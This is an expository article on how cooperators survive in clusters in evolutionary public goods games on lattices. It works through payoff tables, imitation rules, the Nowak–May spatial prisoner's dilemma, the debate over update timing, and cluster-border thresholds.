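# How clustering on a lattice lets cooperators survive in evolutionary public goods games

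## Contributing, free-riding and imitation: the model in a mixed population

The public goods game is a standard model of cooperation in groups. Each member either contributes to a common pool or contributes nothing, the pool grows by a fixed factor, and everyone gets an equal share, including those who contributed nothing. Evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads through a population when successful individuals attract imitators or leave more offspring, uses the game to ask whether contributing can survive. In a mixed population, where anyone may meet or copy anyone, it usually cannot. On a lattice, a regular grid on which players meet and copy only their neighbours, contributors can survive by forming clusters, even though no player remembers, recognises or punishes anyone. This advantage is called spatial reciprocity, or network reciprocity in much of the literature,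 and lattice models of it date back to 1992.

### The game and its dilemma

Take a group of five players. A cooperator, or contributor, always pays a cost of 1 into the pool. A defector, or free-rider, never pays but takes its share all the same. The pool grows by the multiplication factor r, which many papers call the synergy or enhancement factor, and then splits evenly. If n of the G players in the group are cooperators, the payoffs are

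cooperator: r × n / G − 1

defector: r × n / G

With G = 5 and r = 3 that gives:

| Cooperators in the group | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2 | – |

In every row that has both types, the defector earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator because it did not contribute. But a player that switches from defecting to contributing also moves to a different row. A defector in a group with two cooperators earns 1.2; if it contributed, it would become the third cooperator and earn 0.8. Contributing would lower its payoff by 0.4 in any other row too, because each unit returns only r/G = 3/5 = 0.6 to the player who contributed it. This ratio r/G is the normalised factor. The group as a whole gets 3 for every 1 contributed, so five cooperators earn 2 each while five defectors earn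 nothing.

*Public goods games* (Hauert, 2005) describes the laboratory version. Six people receive $10 each, and the experimenter triples whatever they put into the pool and divides it equally among all six. If everyone contributes everything, each leaves with $30. But a contributor gets back only 50 cents of each dollar contributed, so if one person keeps the $10 while the other five contribute theirs, that person leaves with $35 and the others with $25.

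The conflict between player and group exists only while r lies between 1 and G. Below 1, the group gets back less than it puts in, so nobody has a reason to want contributions. Above G, contributing is in a player's own interest, and the gain to everyone else is a by-product. At r = 6 in a group of five, for example, each unit contributed returns 1.2 to the contributor. Defectors still earn 1 more than the cooperators in their own group, but they would earn more if they contributed.

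With two players, the game is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of cooperation between pairs. Its payoffs are R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; T, the temptation, which a defector earns against a cooperator; and S, the sucker's payoff, which that cooperator receives (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017, *Statistical physics of human cooperation*). The dilemma requires T > R > P > S. Setting G = 2 and r = 1.5 in the formulas above satisfies this condition, with T = 0.75, R = 0.5, P = 0 and S = −0.25.

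Hauert shows that one public goods game in a group of G players from a mixed population amounts to G − 1 prisoner's dilemmas, one with each co-player. For five players and r = 3, a cooperator gives its partner 0.6 at a cost of 0.1 in each of the four pair games. This conversion need not hold on a lattice, where the members of one group may have no way of interacting in pairs, as Hauert and McAvoy (2024) point out in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*.

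Most of the theory keeps r constant for convenience, but Hauert and McAvoy expect real returns to rise or fall with the number of contributors. They find that cooperators and defectors can coexist even in a mixed population if r is above G for a lone contributor and sufficiently lower when the whole group contributes.

### Copying the successful

Classical game theory studies what rational players would do when they know that the others are rational too. In the 1970s the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price developed an approach that doesn't assume players reason. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) describes this approach, in which payoff stands for reproductive success. Cooperation is a trait that a player has or lacks, much as a bacterium carries a gene or lacks it, and types that earn more leave more offspring. The same mathematics describes culture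 if players imitate those who do better. Under either interpretation, no player works out that contributing costs 0.4, and a player's type changes only when it takes on another player's type.

For lattice models the standard way to turn this into a procedure is pairwise comparison. A random player compares its payoff with that of one random other player (on a lattice, one of its neighbours) and copies that player's type with probability

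1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff) / K])

Otherwise it keeps its strategy. Suppose a cooperator that earned 0.8 compares itself with a defector that earned 1.8, as in the row with three cooperators. With K = 0.1 the exponent is −10, and the cooperator switches with probability 0.99995. If the defector compared itself with the cooperator instead, it would switch with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. With K = 10 the exponent is only −0.1, and the two probabilities are 0.525 and 0.475, both close to one half.

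K is the noise in the imitation rule. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, an early lattice study from 1997, includes it "to permit irrational choices"; Perc, Jordan and colleagues interpret it as the combined effect of mistakes, imperfect information and outside influences. As K approaches 0, a player copies another if and only if the other earned more. As K grows without limit, payoffs stop affecting the choice. Biologists use the inverse, 1/K, and call it the intensity of selection, so low K means strong selection and high K means weak selection.

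Values of K from different papers are not always directly comparable. A lattice player usually belongs to several groups, and *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) allows for this by dividing the payoff gap by G as well as by K. For groups of five, K = 0.5 in that paper gives as much noise as K = 2.5 without the division. Pairwise comparison is one of several update rules. In others, neighbours compete to fill an emptied site, or a successful player replaces a random neighbour, and on a lattice the choice of rule can change the result.

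### Why cooperators die out when anyone may meet anyone

Let x be the share of cooperators in a large mixed population. An update can change x only if a player compares itself with a player of the other type. A cooperator comparing itself with a defector and a defector comparing itself with a cooperator each have probability x(1 − x). Whether x tends to rise or fall therefore depends on which type is more likely to switch, which is the one that earned less.

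*Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (Takiguchi and Nemoto, 2026) assumes that the cooperator and defector being compared have just played in the same group, so the defector's payoff is always 1 higher. The share of cooperators, x, then falls at the rate x(1 − x) tanh(1/(2K)). The tanh factor is the probability that the cooperator copies the defector minus the probability of the reverse, and it equals 0.76 at K = 0.5. The rate does not depend on the multiplication factor r, so cooperators disappear from any starting share below 1, whether r is 3 or 300.

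Perc, Jordan and colleagues, by contrast, put the threshold for a mixed population at r = G, with defectors winning below it and cooperators above. The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about who shares a group. In the second case, each player draws its co-players afresh from the whole population. Each of the four others is a cooperator with probability x, regardless of the player's own strategy, so cooperators and defectors both expect 4x contributions from their co-players. At r = 3, these are worth 0.6 × 4x = 2.4x to each player. A defector earns 2.4x, while a cooperator earns 2.4x plus 0.6 from its own contribution, minus the 1 it contributed. Hauert (2006), in *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics*, therefore calls the return on a player's own investment the "sole determinant of success". The difference between the cooperator's payoff and the defector's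 is r/G − 1 = −0.4, however common cooperators are.

Under weak selection the copying formula then reduces, up to a constant that sets the speed, to the replicator equation:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(r/G − 1)

Stronger selection speeds up the change in the share of cooperators but doesn't reverse it. At r = 3, the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a third in each unit of time. A population that starts with nineteen cooperators for every defector reaches parity after a little over 7 units and is down to 1% cooperators after about 19. Defectors also take over in the two-player game in *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020), which starts from the same ratio. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) gives the average payoff in the population as (r − 1)x, so it drops from 1.9 towards 0 even though at each step players tend to copy someone who was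 doing better.

In a small population, luck also affects which type takes over. Traulsen and Hauert give a formula for the probability that a type takes over when the payoff gap is constant. For 100 players, half of them cooperators, with r = 3 and random groups of five, the formula gives cooperators a chance below one in a billion at K = 1 and about 11% at K = 10. Their chance would be 50% if payoffs had no effect. In either case, one type eventually takes over the whole population, and the other cannot return because players can copy only types that are still present.

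Hauert and McAvoy's analysis also shows how the two thresholds are related. When N players form random groups of G, cooperators need r above G(N − 1)/(N − G). For groups of five, this threshold is about 5.2 in a population of 100 and 9 in a population of 10. When the whole population forms one group, no r is high enough, which is Takiguchi and Nemoto's result.

Above the threshold, cooperators win although defectors still earn more in every group that contains both. When r = 6 and half the population cooperates, a cooperator's group has on average three cooperators, including itself, so it earns 3 × 1.2 − 1 = 2.6. A defector's group has on average two cooperators, so the defector earns 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. Cooperators earn more on average because groups made up only of cooperators raise their average, while groups made up only of defectors lower the defectors' average. Hauert and McAvoy identify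 this as Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds inside every mixed group reverses in the total.

In a large mixed population, cooperators and defectors have equally generous co-players on average, so a cooperator's group has more contributors only because the cooperator is in it. If cooperators had more generous co-players than defectors, they could match defectors' payoffs at a lower r. At r = 3, each additional contributor adds 0.6 to every member's payoff, and a cooperator earns 0.4 less than a defector with equally generous co-players. Cooperators would therefore earn as much as defectors on average if they had two-thirds of a cooperator more among their four co-players. In general, this difference has to reach G/r − 1.

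### What a player without memory cannot do

The basic lattice model excludes some well-known ways to sustain cooperation without spatial structure. One is repeated play. If two partners are likely enough to meet again, each can make its cooperation depend on what the other did last time, and Perc, Jordan and colleagues report that people in prisoner's dilemma experiments cooperate more when another round is more likely. Another is reputation, since people are more willing to cooperate when others can observe them. Both require players to tell partners apart and act on what they know about them.

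A cooperator contributes in every group, whatever happened before, and a defector never contributes. Players on a lattice meet the same neighbours repeatedly, but no type in the model can respond to that. When a player updates, it uses only its own payoff and one neighbour's, and it remembers neither afterwards. It cannot withhold its contribution from a known free-rider, fine it or leave the group. The lattice can therefore help cooperators only by determining who is next to whom.

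### The lattice

The usual lattice is a square grid of L × L sites with one player on each. The von Neumann neighbourhood of a site is the four nearest sites, and the Moore neighbourhood is the eight surrounding it. The edges wrap round, joining the last column to the first and the last row to the first, so every player has the same number of neighbours.

Other lattices change the number of neighbours or the way they connect. On the honeycomb lattice a site has three, on the triangular lattice six, and on the kagomé lattice, a pattern of triangles joined at their corners, four. The clustering coefficient measures the share of a site's neighbours that are neighbours of each other. It is 0 on the square lattice with four neighbours and on the honeycomb lattice, 1/3 on the kagomé and 2/5 on the triangular lattice. (It describes the grid, and has nothing to do with clusters of cooperators.)

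A simulation starts with cooperators and defectors scattered at random, usually half of each. In one elementary step, a random player and a random neighbour collect their payoffs, and one copies the other with a probability given by the pairwise-comparison formula. A Monte Carlo step consists of L² elementary steps, so each player gets one chance to change on average, though about 37% get none in any given Monte Carlo step. A simulation can also update all players at once, but Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues warn that this can produce spurious results, especially when K is close to 0.

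They recommend grids with L between 200 and 1,600, because a type can die out by chance on a small grid. They also recommend running 10,000 to a million Monte Carlo steps before measuring the share of cooperators. The procedure has hardly changed since. The lattice simulations in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) use four neighbours, wrapped edges and the same copying formula, with a small rate of random mutation added, and average the results over the last 5,000 of 30,000 steps.

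In the public goods game, a player and its four neighbours form a group of G = 5. Each neighbour is also the centre of a group, so every player belongs to five groups. Its payoff may be what it earns in its own group alone (the focal payoff) or the sum over all five (the accumulated payoff). Two neighbours on the square lattice share two of these groups. A defector earns 1 more than a cooperator in any group they share, so with accumulated payoffs a cooperator has to make up a lead of 2 over a neighbouring defector in the three groups that the defector does not belong to.

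## Cooperators and defectors on a grid, 1992–1994

The study of cooperation on lattices began with *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos*, which Martin Nowak and Robert May published in *Nature* in 1992. Their model uses the two-player prisoner's dilemma rather than a group game, so a reader can count neighbours to work out whether cooperators or defectors gain ground at a border. Nowak and May found that the two types can coexist in patterns that never seem to settle. Within a year, Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance objected that this result came from updating all players at once. It took until 2022 to establish whether the patterns are chaotic.

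### The rules

May sets out the model in full in *Necessity and Chance*, the printed version of a 1994 lecture. Each site of a square grid holds one player, either a cooperator or a defector. When two cooperators meet, each earns 1. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns b, which is greater than 1, and the cooperator earns 0. Two defectors earn 0 each. In the notation of the prisoner's dilemma, R = 1, T = b and S = P = 0, so b is the only parameter.

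Strictly, P should be greater than S, but May reports that giving P a small positive value does not change the results qualitatively. The simplification still favors cooperators somewhat, because a cooperator that meets a defector loses nothing, whereas it would lose something in the two-player public goods game.

Each player plays its eight surrounding neighbours and itself, and adds up what it earns. To make sense of self-interaction, May suggests thinking of each site as the territory of an organised group whose members also deal with one another. Playing itself earns a cooperator one extra point and a defector none. Every site then passes simultaneously to the highest scorer among its owner and the eight neighbours. The rules are deterministic. A player's next strategy depends on the 25 sites of the 5 × 5 square around it, because its neighbours' scores depend on their own neighbours.

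### Counting scores at the border

On a straight border between cooperators and defectors, a front-row cooperator earns 1 from itself, 2 from the cooperators beside it and 3 from those behind it, for a total of 6. A front-row defector has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b, so it switches to cooperation if 3b is less than the 6 earned by the cooperators it touches, which means b below 2. Front-row cooperators don't switch, because each touches a second-row cooperator that has no defecting neighbours and earns 9. When b is below 2, the border therefore moves one row into the defectors' territory in every generation.

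In a square block of defectors surrounded by cooperators, each corner defector has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5b. Each of those neighbours touches a cooperator that earns 9, so the corner defector converts them only if 5b > 9, or b > 1.8. At b = 1.9, for example, cooperators win along the sides of the block with a payoff of 6 against 5.7, while defectors win at the corners with 9.5 against 9.

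Self-interaction shifts these numbers. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, a chapter of the book *Evolutionary Dynamics*, leaves it out, which lowers every cooperator's score by 1:

| | With self-interaction | Without self-interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Front-row cooperator against front-row defector | 6 against 3b | 5 against 3b |
| Cooperators advance along straight borders if | b < 2 | b < 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |
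| Corner defector against interior cooperator | 5b against 9 | 5b against 8 |
| Defectors advance at corners if | b > 9/5 = 1.8 | b > 8/5 = 1.6 |
| Range in which both can advance | 1.8 to 2 | 1.6 to 1.67 |

A value of b therefore means little unless the rules about self-interaction are also given. At b = 1.7, cooperators advance along a straight border in the 1992 model but not in the 2006 version.

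The same counting explains what happens to small groups. Without self-interaction, a lone cooperator earns 0 and disappears in one step. Four cooperators in a square earn 3 each, while the defectors along the sides earn 2b, so the square grows if b is below 3/2. A 3 × 3 block survives at higher values of b. The cooperator in its centre earns 8 whatever the defectors outside do, and all eight others touch it, so none of them switches until a defector outside earns more than 8, which requires b above 8/3. When b is between 5/3 and 8/3, the block neither grows nor shrinks, although every defector at the middle of a side earns more than the cooperator it faces.

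A lone defector among cooperators earns 8b and converts all eight neighbours, but then it sits at the centre of a block of nine defectors and earns nothing. Only the defectors at the edge of the block still have cooperators to exploit. Nowak shows that what happens next depends on b. If b is below 6/5, the block shrinks back to one defector in a single step, and the cycle starts again. Between 6/5 and 7/5 it first becomes a cross of five, and between 7/5 and 8/5 it stays at nine. It grows only above 8/5, when the corner defectors start to outscore the cooperators around them. In a mixed population, a defector's success doesn't hurt it locally in this way, because its new imitators are no more likely to meet it than anyone else is.

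The argument also works with fewer than eight neighbours. With four, Nowak finds the same kind of shifting coexistence for b between 4/3 and 3/2. On a hexagonal lattice, where each player has six neighbours, cooperators and defectors also coexist, but the patterns hardly move. In *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2002), Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein repeated the border analysis for four neighbours and all four payoffs, and confirmed the critical values that Nowak and May had found by simulation. One of their runs used R = 3, S = 0, T = 3.5 and P = 0.5, a strict prisoner's dilemma, and started from a random half-and-half mixture on a 40 × 40 grid. Cooperators first fell back to a few small clusters, which then grew until cooperators were the majority.

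### Shifting patterns and a share of 0.318

When b is between 1.8 and 2 in the original model, clusters of cooperators and clusters of defectors grow into each other's territory, collide and break up. The pattern changes in every generation, but the share of cooperators hardly changes. May reports that it fluctuates around 0.318 for almost all starting proportions and arrangements. One of his examples starts with 60% cooperators scattered over a 400 × 400 grid and runs for 300 generations.

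The number 0.318 comes from a different starting point, a single defector in a field of cooperators. Because the rules treat all directions alike, the defectors' territory stays symmetrical as it grows, forming patterns that May compares to Persian carpets. When t is a power of 2, the territory at generation t is a solid square with sides of 2t + 1. Over the next t generations its corners grow outwards while cooperators invade its sides, until at generation 2t it is a solid square again, about twice as wide.

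May estimates the share of cooperators between those two moments. After i further generations the structure covers a square with sides of 2t + 1 + 2i, and the cooperators inside it number roughly 4 × 2i × (2t + 1 − 2i). Let s = i/t run from 0 to 1. For large t, the share of cooperators is then

4s(1 − s) / (1 + s)²

This is 0 at the start, rises to one half at s = 1/3 and returns to 0 at s = 1. Its average over the interval is 12 ln 2 − 8, or about 0.318.

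May calls this formula a crude approximation, but it fits the symmetrical patterns better than he and Nowak expected. It also fits the irregular patterns that grow from random starts, although these have no solid squares and no doubling, and May has no explanation for this. The formula was derived only for the symmetrical patterns, and no one had shown that its fit to the irregular ones, which matter more, was more than a numerical coincidence. Without self-interaction, the corresponding share in Nowak's simulations is close to 0.30.

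### Updating one site at a time

Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), accepted the payoffs and the copying rule but objected to updating all players at once. They argued that in most social settings, people and organisms act at different moments, often on late or imperfect information, so a simulation of them should update one random player at a time.

Huberman and Glance reran Nowak and May's best-known example, a single defector at the centre of a 99 × 99 field of cooperators, with b between 1.8 and 2. When they updated all sites together, they reproduced the symmetrical pattern. When they updated one site at a time, with the same average number of updates per generation, every player was a defector within about a hundred generations. The same happened whenever the starting grid contained at least one defector, and they concluded that Nowak and May's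 claims about territory and cooperation were in doubt.

The scores at the border explain this outcome. Take b = 1.9 and a straight border, and suppose one front-row defector switches to cooperation before the others update. The defector beside it now has four cooperating neighbours instead of three and earns 7.6. The cooperators it touches earn at most 7, so it stays a defector. When the new cooperator next updates, it copies that defector and switches back. Under simultaneous updating, the whole row switches together, so no defector gains a fourth cooperating neighbour. A defector at the corner of a block earns 9.5 against 9 regardless of the update order. So the sides of a defector block stop retreating, while its corners keep advancing. In his 2006 chapter, Nowak accepts that randomness disturbs straight borders and that irregular ones favour defectors.

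Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 with *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation*. As May summarises the work, they generalised the models by scattering players irregularly over the plane, giving neighbours a chance of winning a site that depended on their scores instead of always choosing the best, and updating sites in continuous time. Cooperators and defectors still coexisted over a broad range of values of b. May conceded that the carpets disappear under any of these changes, but he had never claimed they were biologically important. He also thought it extreme to treat simultaneous updating as generally unrealistic, because all sites change hands together in a species whose generations do not overlap.

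In Nowak's example, cooperators spread from a 3 × 3 block surrounded by defectors, with b = 1.59, no self-interaction and one random site updated at a time. This does not contradict Huberman and Glance's run, which lies on the other side of the corner threshold, where a block of defectors can grow. In Nowak's case, a corner defector earns 7.95, less than the 8 an interior cooperator earns, so a block of defectors cannot grow.

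*Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (Hauert, 2002) makes a broader comparison, covering both ways of updating, neighbourhoods of four and eight, and three copying rules over a wide range of payoffs. The results were almost the same whether players updated together or one by one. Randomness in copying mattered more. When players copied a neighbour with a probability proportional to its score, cooperators could hardly persist in the prisoner's dilemma. But this comparison cannot settle what happens in the disputed range from 1.8 to 2, because Hauert varied the payoffs in steps of 0.2, the width of the whole range, and followed each run for 48 generations, about half as long as defectors needed to take over in Huberman and Glance's simulation.

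Huberman and Glance were right that the most famous case, the shifting coexistence for b between 1.8 and 2 with a steady cooperator share of 0.318, depends on simultaneous updating. Their broader doubt about cooperation in space does not follow, because at lower b clusters survive without simultaneous updating. In their own simulations, cooperation also returned when players updated one at a time but reacted to out-of-date scores, and longer delays brought more of it. Most later lattice studies update one random player at a time, so the results on group games do not depend on the timing used in 1992.

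### Why the patterns must end in a cycle

May defines deterministic chaos by its extreme sensitivity to starting conditions, which makes long forecasts impossible even for someone who knows the rule exactly. The word implies that the motion never settles into a repeating pattern. Nowak and May's model cannot meet that condition on a finite grid because, as Nowak noted in 2006, the grid has only finitely many states and so must eventually repeat itself. Wu, Fu and Wang proved this in *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* (2022) and looked for the cycles.

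The theorem covers any finite population, on a lattice or any other network, in which all players update together and each copies the highest scorer among itself and its neighbors. It requires that a cooperator and a defector never have equal scores, since a tie would leave the next strategy undecided. In the 1992 model a cooperator can earn any whole number from 1 to 9 and a defector any whole-number multiple of b from 0 to 8b. These scores can be equal for only thirteen values of b between 1 and 2, among them 9/8, 3/2 and 9/5.

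For every other b, the present state of the grid determines the next one. A grid of N sites has 2^N possible states, so some state must recur within 2^N generations. From then on, the grid repeats the same cycle forever. If the cycle has length 1, the pattern stands still. A fixed rule for breaking ties would make the argument work at the thirteen exceptional values too.

The guarantee of an eventual cycle is weak on its own, because a grid of 9,801 sites has 2^N, or about 10 to the power 2,950, possible patterns. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the wait was short for b between 1.75 and 1.8. One 400 × 400 grid that started with 60% cooperators entered a cycle of 840 patterns at generation 82. In this range, defectors survive in thin lines between large areas of cooperators, and only players along the lines switch strategies. For b between 1.8 and 2, a 20 × 20 grid settled within hundreds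 of generations, but 30 × 30 grids generally needed between one and ten million or more. On a 400 × 400 grid, no cycle had appeared after 1.5 million generations.

They also followed the 99 × 99 grid with one defector at its centre, the case Huberman and Glance had rerun. With simultaneous updating, it entered a cycle of length 4 at generation 1,016,833,950. By then only 96 of the 9,801 players (0.98%) were cooperators, in sixteen rotating clusters of six, far below the estimated 31.8%. On the 30 × 30 grids, too, the final share of cooperators was much lower than the average over any stretch of the earlier, irregular phase.

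So 0.318 describes a temporary phase, and on a finite grid "chaos" can refer only to that phase. Nowak calls it transient chaos. Its end matters a great deal on a 20 × 20 grid but very little on a large one, where the phase lasts longer than most simulations and, by Nowak's estimate, can outlast the universe. The theorem does not apply to an infinite grid, which has infinitely many possible states. The claim about cooperation still holds literally, because in the 99 × 99 run the sixteen clusters of cooperators keep turning forever, surrounded by defectors.

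Wu and colleagues extend the proof to public goods games on lattices. For groups of five and accumulated payoffs, a cooperator and a defector can tie only if r equals 25 divided by a whole number, so for nearly every r the grid must again settle or cycle. This holds only if each player copies the best scorer without error and all players update at the same time. Updating one random player at a time, or copying with noise as in pairwise comparison, makes the next state random, so the argument from repeated states fails. Nowak expects every finite population of this kind to end with a single type, though usually only after longer than the life of the universe. In Huberman and Glance's run, this took about a hundred generations.

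## From pairs to groups, 2002–2003: payoffs at the edge of a cluster

In Nowak and May's model, a player's score depended only on the sites next to it. In a group game it also depends on sites further away, because a neighbour's group includes that neighbour's other neighbours. *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games* (Szabó and Hauert, 2002) put the public goods game on a square lattice, and *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries* (Hauert and Szabó, 2003) compared it across several lattices. Both papers are mostly about players who may abstain, but each starts with only cooperators and defectors and finds that cooperators survive in clusters once r is high enough. *Punishment and reputation in spatial public goods games* (Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund, 2003) likewise found that local interaction promotes cooperation in groups of three.

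### Focal and accumulated payoffs

Szabó and Hauert regarded the accumulated payoff, the sum over all five of a player's groups, as the rigorous score. Their simulations used the focal payoff, from the player's own group only, because it ran faster and suited the approximate calculation they made alongside the simulations. Most later work on public goods games uses accumulated payoffs, but some related models use focal payoffs. Lim and Masuda (2024), in *To Be a Truster or Not to Be*, note that an earlier network version of the trust game, in which investors give money to trustees who may keep it, used only the payoff from the group centred on the player.

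Focal payoffs make the group game equivalent to G − 1 prisoner's dilemmas, although Szabó and Hauert expected this shortcut to cause only minor changes. The equivalence holds on a lattice as it does in a mixed population, because a player's group consists of exactly the neighbours it would meet in the pair games. The 2003 paper gives the conversion for any r and G. In each pair game, a cooperator gives its partner r/G at a cost of (G − r)/(G(G − 1)).

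Simulations support this. In *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*, Hauert and Szabó (2025) found that cooperators in the pair game with four neighbours die out at a cost-to-benefit ratio of about 0.021 when K is a tenth of the benefit. This ratio converts to r = 4.61. In the 2002 group game, which used focal payoffs, nearly the same noise and a small cost for switching strategy, cooperators died out below r = 4.526.

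With accumulated payoffs the game no longer reduces to pair games with the four neighbours, since eight other sites also affect a player's income.

### Counting contributions by weight

In *Cooperation in regular lattices*, Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022) treat a player's accumulated payoff from all five games as the payoff from one large game. Each site in that game is weighted by the number of groups it shares with the player.

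On the square lattice with four neighbours, the player's own site has weight 5, because it contributes to all five groups. A nearest neighbour shares two groups with the player, one centred on each of them. A diagonal neighbour also shares two, centred on the two sites that touch them both. A site two steps away in a straight line shares only the group centred on the site in between. This gives the following weights, with the player in the middle:

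```
.  .  1  .  .
.  2  2  2  .
1  2  5  2  1
.  2  2  2  .
.  .  1  .  .
```

These counts add up to 25 because each player belongs to five groups of five. Eight of the thirteen sites lie beyond the player's nearest neighbours. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, had already argued that shared groups in effect link players who are not neighbours, and used this to explain why noise affects group games and pair games differently. But players still copy only their nearest neighbours.

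Each contribution pays r/5 to every member of the group, so a player's income is r/5 times the total weight of the cooperating sites around it, including its own if it cooperates. A cooperator also pays 5, one unit into each group. Suppose a cooperator has n₂ other cooperators on weight-2 sites and n₁ on weight-1 sites, while a neighbouring defector has m₂ and m₁. Their payoffs are

cooperator: (r/5)(5 + 2n₂ + n₁) − 5

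defector: (r/5)(2m₂ + m₁)

Let a = n₂ − m₂ and b = n₁ − m₁ be the cooperator's leads in the two kinds of site. The cooperator earns more if

r > 25 / (5 + 2a + b)

If the denominator is zero or negative, no r is high enough. When a and b are both zero, the condition is r > 5, the mixed-population threshold r = G. Clustering helps cooperators only if it makes 2a + b positive. The cooperator starts at a disadvantage here because it occupies one of the defector's weight-2 sites, while the defector, which contributes nothing, occupies one of the cooperator's weight-2 sites.

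With focal payoffs, only a player's nearest neighbours affect its payoff. The cooperator then earns more than the defector if r > 5/(1 + d), where d is how many more cooperating neighbours the cooperator has than the defector.

### Thresholds for a single player, a block and a border

A lone cooperator among defectors has no other contributor in any of its groups. It earns r − 5, while each neighbouring defector earns 2r/5, so the cooperator does better only if r exceeds 25/3, or about 8.33. At r = 3, the cooperator earns −2 and each neighbouring defector earns 1.2.

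In a 2 × 2 block, each cooperator has the other three at weight 2 and earns 11r/5 − 5. A defector touching the block has two cooperators at weight 2 and one at weight 1, and earns r. Here a = 1 and b = −1, and the threshold for r drops to 25/6, or about 4.17.

On a straight border between cooperators and defectors, each cooperator has five other cooperators at weight 2 and three at weight 1, so it receives 18r/5 before subtracting its contributions of 5. The defector facing it has three cooperators at weight 2 and one at weight 1, so it receives 7r/5. These counts give a = 2 and b = 2, so the cooperator has the higher payoff if r is above 25/11, or about 2.27. At r = 3, the cooperator's payoff is 5.8 and the defector's is 4.2.

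The same method covers other arrangements:

| Cooperator's position | a | b | Accumulated: r above | Focal: r above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone among defectors | −1 | 0 | 8.33 | never |
| In a 2 × 2 block | 1 | −1 | 4.17 | 2.5 |
| At the corner of a large square block | 1 | 1 | 3.13 | 2.5 |
| On a diagonal border | 2 | 0 | 2.78 | 5 |
| On a straight border | 2 | 2 | 2.27 | 1.67 |
| One step ahead of a straight border, against the defector beside it | −1 | 0 | 8.33 | never |
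| Facing the tip of a line of defectors, one site wide | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Next to a lone defector | −1 | 0 | 8.33 | never |

Accumulated payoffs favour cooperators more than focal payoffs do overall, even though focal payoffs make a straight border easier to hold, with a threshold of r = 5/3 instead of 25/11. The difference comes from diagonal borders, which make up much of a real front. On a diagonal border, a cooperator and the defector it faces each have two cooperating neighbours. Under focal payoffs, the cooperator therefore gains no advantage from its neighbours and needs r above 5, as it would in a mixed population. Accumulated payoffs also depend on the cooperators further back, which lowers the threshold to 2.78. Flores and colleagues ran both versions with the same noise and generally found more cooperators with accumulated payoffs at the same r.

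### How the interior supports the border

The border holds because of the cooperators behind the front row. In a single row of cooperators with defectors on both sides, each cooperator has a weight of 11 from itself and its own row, while a defector beside the row has 6. The difference is 5, so the row holds only if r is above 5, which means clustering gives it no advantage.

A second row of cooperators behind the first adds 6 to the front cooperator's total but only 1 to the defector's, because the defector shares only one group with the second row. This lowers the threshold to 2.5. A third row adds 1 to the cooperator's total and nothing to the defector's, which lowers the threshold to 2.27. Further rows don't change either total.

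At r = 3 the border cooperator therefore gets 4.2 from the rows behind it and 3.6 from the other cooperators in the front row. Its own five contributions cost 5 and return 3. Without the contributions from the rows behind, it would earn 1.6, less than the defector. Interior cooperators still do well while providing this support. One with no defectors in range earns 10, more than anyone at the border.

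### Why copying has to be local

When neighbours copy a successful player, the player's own payoff also changes, rising if it is a cooperator and falling if it is a defector. At r = 3, a lone defector among cooperators earns 12, the highest possible payoff on this lattice. If its four neighbours copy it, its payoff falls to 7.2, and if the diagonal and two-step sites also defect, it earns nothing. A lone cooperator among defectors starts at −2. It would earn 2.8 if its four neighbours copied it, and 10 if all twelve sites cooperated. Peña and Rochat (2012), in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, describe the same two feedbacks for hubs, the players with very many connections in irregular networks.

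Both feedbacks depend on players imitating others nearby. If players could copy anyone in the population, the lone defector would keep earning 12, and a successful cooperator would gain nothing from imitators scattered among defectors.

Local groups matter for the same reason. Flores and colleagues kept the group size the same but drew each player's co-players at random from the whole population at every step. Cooperators then survived only if r was above G, with either kind of payoff.

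Several studies have separated the neighbours a player interacts with from those it copies. In their 2025 paper on the pair game, Hauert and Szabó let players interact with their four nearest neighbours but copy only their four diagonal ones. This divides the lattice like a chessboard. Players on black squares play only with those on white squares and copy only other players on black. The players a defector exploits therefore never copy it, so its success does not turn them into defectors. When cooperators gave up little enough payoff, the two colours could develop very different levels of cooperation, and after large bursts of defection the runs usually ended with everyone on one colour cooperating and everyone on the other defecting.

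Inaba and Akiyama (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement*, widened the range of copying step by step in a public goods game on networks of 1,000 players with four neighbours on average, while keeping groups local. With pairwise comparison, cooperation at first declined as players copied from further away, as in earlier studies, and then partly recovered or stopped falling. The recovery is weak evidence against the argument above, because the published example has r = 5, the average group size. At that value players get back on average about the full amount of their own contribution, so cooperators hardly need clusters. Inaba and Akiyama do report that changing r made little difference to the general pattern, but even in their example cooperation could stay below its level with purely local copying after the recovery.

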